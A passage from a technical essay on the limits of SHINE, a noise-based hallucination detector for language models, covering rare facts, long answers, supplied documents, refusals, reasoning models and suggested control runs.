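Sometimes the answer depends on a word that is not an entity. In the question about Clapton and Stewart, that word is "not", and SHINE never adds noise to it. Lee and colleagues mention extending the method to other keywords, but this would require a new cut-off.

### Rare but true facts

Suppose a model's training data includes one page about a small museum, and the model gives the museum's founding year correctly. SHINE would probably add little noise to the museum's unusual name, and the model may link the name to the year only weakly, so the score could fall below the cut-off.

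Lee and colleagues measured false alarms, but not how their rate varies with the rarity of the subject or fact. The Model Knowledge Test flagged as fabricated 13% of Llama 2's aligned answers about real things, 12% of Llama 3's and 21% of Mistral's. The rates were 6% to 9% for aligned biographies and 0% to 3% for correct trivia answers. The model could reliably get all these subjects or facts right, so the rates probably understate the problem for obscure ones.

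One sign of this failure is a low score for an answer whose precise details stay the same across samples. A model guessing among a hundred possible years would rarely give the same one ten times, though a model can also repeat a false year it has learned. The next step is to look the fact up. If it is true, scoring the answer again without the likelihood adjustment shows whether reduced noise caused the false alarm.

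### Long answers and supplied documents

In the answer about the red kite, the divergences fell in the second sentence because the first had already supplied the relevant information. The test can also make the opposite mistake and pass an answer that starts accurately but ends with invented claims. Suppose a biography has ten tokens about a director's real career with divergences of 1.6 nats each, followed by ten tokens about an invented film with divergences of 0.1 nats each. SHINE averages the highest half of the divergences, so the score is 1.6 and the whole biography passes.

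Plotting the divergence at each token shows the drop, but the same drop can occur when the second sentence is true. To tell a true sentence from an invented one, a tester can place the second sentence directly after the question and score it again. Its divergences should rise if it is based on knowledge of the director, because the first sentence no longer supplies the information, and stay low if it is invented. This check is untested, and sentences that rely on the previous one for their meaning would need small edits.

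Documents supplied in the prompt cause a similar problem from the start. One HaluEval prompt includes a text saying that 750 Seventh Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are skyscrapers in New York City, then asks which city they are in. Adding noise only to the two addresses leaves "New York City" readable in the text, so the correct answer barely changes and looks fabricated. Adding noise to the city's name as well would make the score depend mostly on whether the model can still read the document, rather than on what it learned in training.

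Lee and colleagues avoided this by skipping the Model Knowledge Test on HaluEval. If a tester runs it anyway, a low score with the document and a high score without it indicate that the answer came from the document. It is then more useful to check whether the document supports the answer. GASP, a 2026 method from Tong and colleagues, removes retrieved passages one at a time and rescores the same answer. Checking the answer against a reliable text can work better. On all ScientistQA questions, a fact-checking model with access to the scientists' profiles reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.794 for keyword removal.

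### Models that refuse

Qwen 2.5 7B refused too many questions about invented things for Lee and colleagues to build a set of fabricated answers. Frequent refusals leave little data for setting a cut-off. If a model refused 95% of the benchmark's 2,078 questions about invented things, only about 104 fabricated answers would remain, and half of those would go to the test set. The 104 would also be unusual, since they would probably involve names that sound real or hint at a meaning. A tester could tell the model to guess, but forced guesses may differ from what it makes up without that instruction.

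Newer models don't all refuse more often. Gemma 3 12B, which is newer than Qwen 2.5, answered most of Jung and Gonen's questions about invented terms as if the terms were real. Yu and colleagues report that training models to reason may make them less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. They also cite a comparison of 12 pairs of models, each with one model trained to reason and one without that training. In all four pairs where the reasoning model learned from worked examples and then reinforcement learning, it did better than its counterpart on two sets of factual questions, but in the three pairs that used only reinforcement learning, it did worse on TriviaQA. The training data and methods differed between pairs, so the comparison can't show that reasoning itself caused either result. None of the 58 sources Yu and colleagues examined on this point isolates a change that improves reasoning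 while making factual answers less reliable.

The test also fails on refusals. If a model replies that it knows of no animal called Hornoda, adding noise leaves the name just as unfamiliar, so the refusal stays likely and the score is low. SHINE would then classify a correct refusal as fabricated. This error is easy to spot by reading a few flagged answers, and separating refusals before scoring fixes it.

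For known names, a tendency to refuse might help the test. Noise could make "Pika" look unfamiliar, and a model trained to admit ignorance would then give more probability to the first words of a refusal, which would raise the score. But the score would mainly reflect whether the model recognises the name. An answer about an actress whose name the model knows would pass even if the model invented the year of her third film. Looking at the first few tokens separately would show how much of the score comes from this effect.

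### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. If a model writes that pikas are small relatives of rabbits that live among rocks at high elevations, the final answer "rocky mountain slopes" follows from that text. Adding noise to "Pika" then hardly changes the answer, because the reasoning has already restated the facts in ordinary words.

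A standard identity for the KL divergence shows where the dependence goes. Let R be the reasoning and A the final answer, and let P and Q be the model's probabilities without and with noise:

KL( P(R, A) ‖ Q(R, A) ) = KL( P(R) ‖ Q(R) ) + E[ KL( P(A | R) ‖ Q(A | R) ) ].

E averages over the chains of reasoning the model might generate without noise. If the reasoning contains everything the answer needs, the second term is close to zero, however much the model learned in training. All the dependence on the name is then in the first term, so scoring only the final answer gives low scores for both the pika and the Hornoda.

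Scoring the reasoning as well doesn't solve the problem, because most of its words don't depend directly on the name. Suppose a direct answer has 20 tokens, 8 of which change by 2 nats and the rest by 0.02. SHINE averages the half of the tokens that change most, which gives 1.60 nats. If the model instead writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, and 40 of them change by 2 nats and the rest by 0.02, the average falls to 0.18. With a cut-off near 1, the test would pass the direct answer but classify the longer response as fabricated. Reasoning also tends to replace the name with "it" or "the animal", which receive no noise.

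No one has published a test of SHINE on reasoning models, but written reasoning makes other detectors less accurate. Cheng and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without instructions to reason step by step, and used the probability each model gave its chosen option to detect wrong answers. One was a small Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025.

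| Model | Questions | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning | AUROC, direct | AUROC, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | ARC-Challenge (science) | 67% | 88% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | MMLU (many subjects) | 55% | 77% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Challenge | 91% | 98% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 81% | 92% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

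Reasoning fixed many errors but made the model more confident in the ones that remained. In the example about the Earth and the Sun, the model kept its wrong answer after reasoning, and the detector's warning weakened. Part of the fall in AUROC may come from selection, since reasoning could correct the easily detected errors and leave those that were always hard to detect. In broader tests, Cheng and colleagues found that methods based on agreement between samples held up better than those based on internal vectors or the model's rating of itself.

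A detector that reads the reasoning may also depend on the final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer and Vu, 2026) proposes two controls. One replaces the final answer with the correct one and keeps the reasoning, and the other removes the steps that announce an answer. If a detector's accuracy collapses, it was relying on the answer rather than the reasoning. Zollicoffer and Vu conclude that detectors often fail to separate the answer from the reasoning. Their own simple score, based on features such as hedging words and the length of steps, matched or beat existing methods.

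*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats hallucination as a state that develops during the reasoning, and tracks it step by step using the model's internal vectors. SHINE could similarly report the largest divergences in each step instead of one average. A peak where the model first mentions rocks and high elevations would suggest knowledge of the pika. But Yu and colleagues point out that the written steps are not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer, so a sentence like "I recall that pikas live on rocky slopes" is not by itself evidence of recall.

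A simpler check is to delete the reasoning, put the final answer directly after the question and score that. The answer about the pika should then depend on the name again. But if the model needs several steps to reach a conclusion, the conclusion may look made up without them. The other option is to let the model write new reasoning with the noisy name and compare the final answers, but this loses the main convenience of scoring a fixed text.

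### Control runs

Adding noise to an unrelated phrase shows how much of the score comes from strange input alone. The phrase should have as many tokens as the name and receive noise of the same strength. Tong and colleagues also kept their control phrases at least eight tokens away from any keyword, matched their position in the question where they could, and chose them without looking at the results. "What is the habitat of Pika?" has no spare phrase, so a tester could begin every prompt with an instruction such as "Please answer in one short sentence" and add noise to part of that. If noise on the name gives a score of 1.2 nats and noise on the phrase gives 0.1, the name accounts for most of the change, but if the phrase gives 0.9, the score can't be trusted because strange input alone could account for most of it.

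Adding equal noise to every name, as in the early trial with 36 answers, shows whether a gap in scores comes from the model's knowledge or from the spelling of the names. Suppose a well-known name scores 1.2 nats and an unlikely one 0.3 with SHINE's usual weights. If both score about 1.2 with equal noise, the original gap came from the weights. If the gap remains, the model uses the two names differently. The tester should repeat this at several noise levels, because a level that hides a long name may be too weak to hide a short one.

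Swapping in another real name avoids strange embeddings, but it suits only known subjects, and a replacement as similar as the marmot is to the pika would hide a real dependence on the name. Replacing an invented name such as "Hornoda" with "camel" adds knowledge, so the predictions could change a lot even though the model knew nothing about the original name. The test should therefore swap an invented name for another invented name, which should hardly change the predictions.

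Tong and colleagues' average embedding is another alternative to noise. It gives the same result every time, so one run is enough, but ordinary text never produces that vector either.

The last control is a set of rare real names. A tester could collect 100 obscure subjects about which the model answers correctly, and match each with an invented name that has the same number of tokens and about the same probability under the model. The questions should have many possible answers, such as years or people's names, so that the model is unlikely to guess correctly. If the rare subjects score as low as the invented ones, the test is detecting rarity rather than missing knowledge. If 40 of the 100 correct answers fall below the cut-off, the false-alarm rate for such subjects is probably between 30% and 50%, well above the rates Lee and colleagues measured.

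All questions about the same subject should go into the same half of the data, whether that half is used to set the cut-off or to test it. Tong and colleagues found that letting subjects appear on both sides of the split raised one trained detector's AUROC from below 0.77 to 0.90, because the detector could learn patterns specific to particular people. SHINE has far fewer fitted parameters, so it should gain less from such overlap, but keeping the subjects separate has no drawback.
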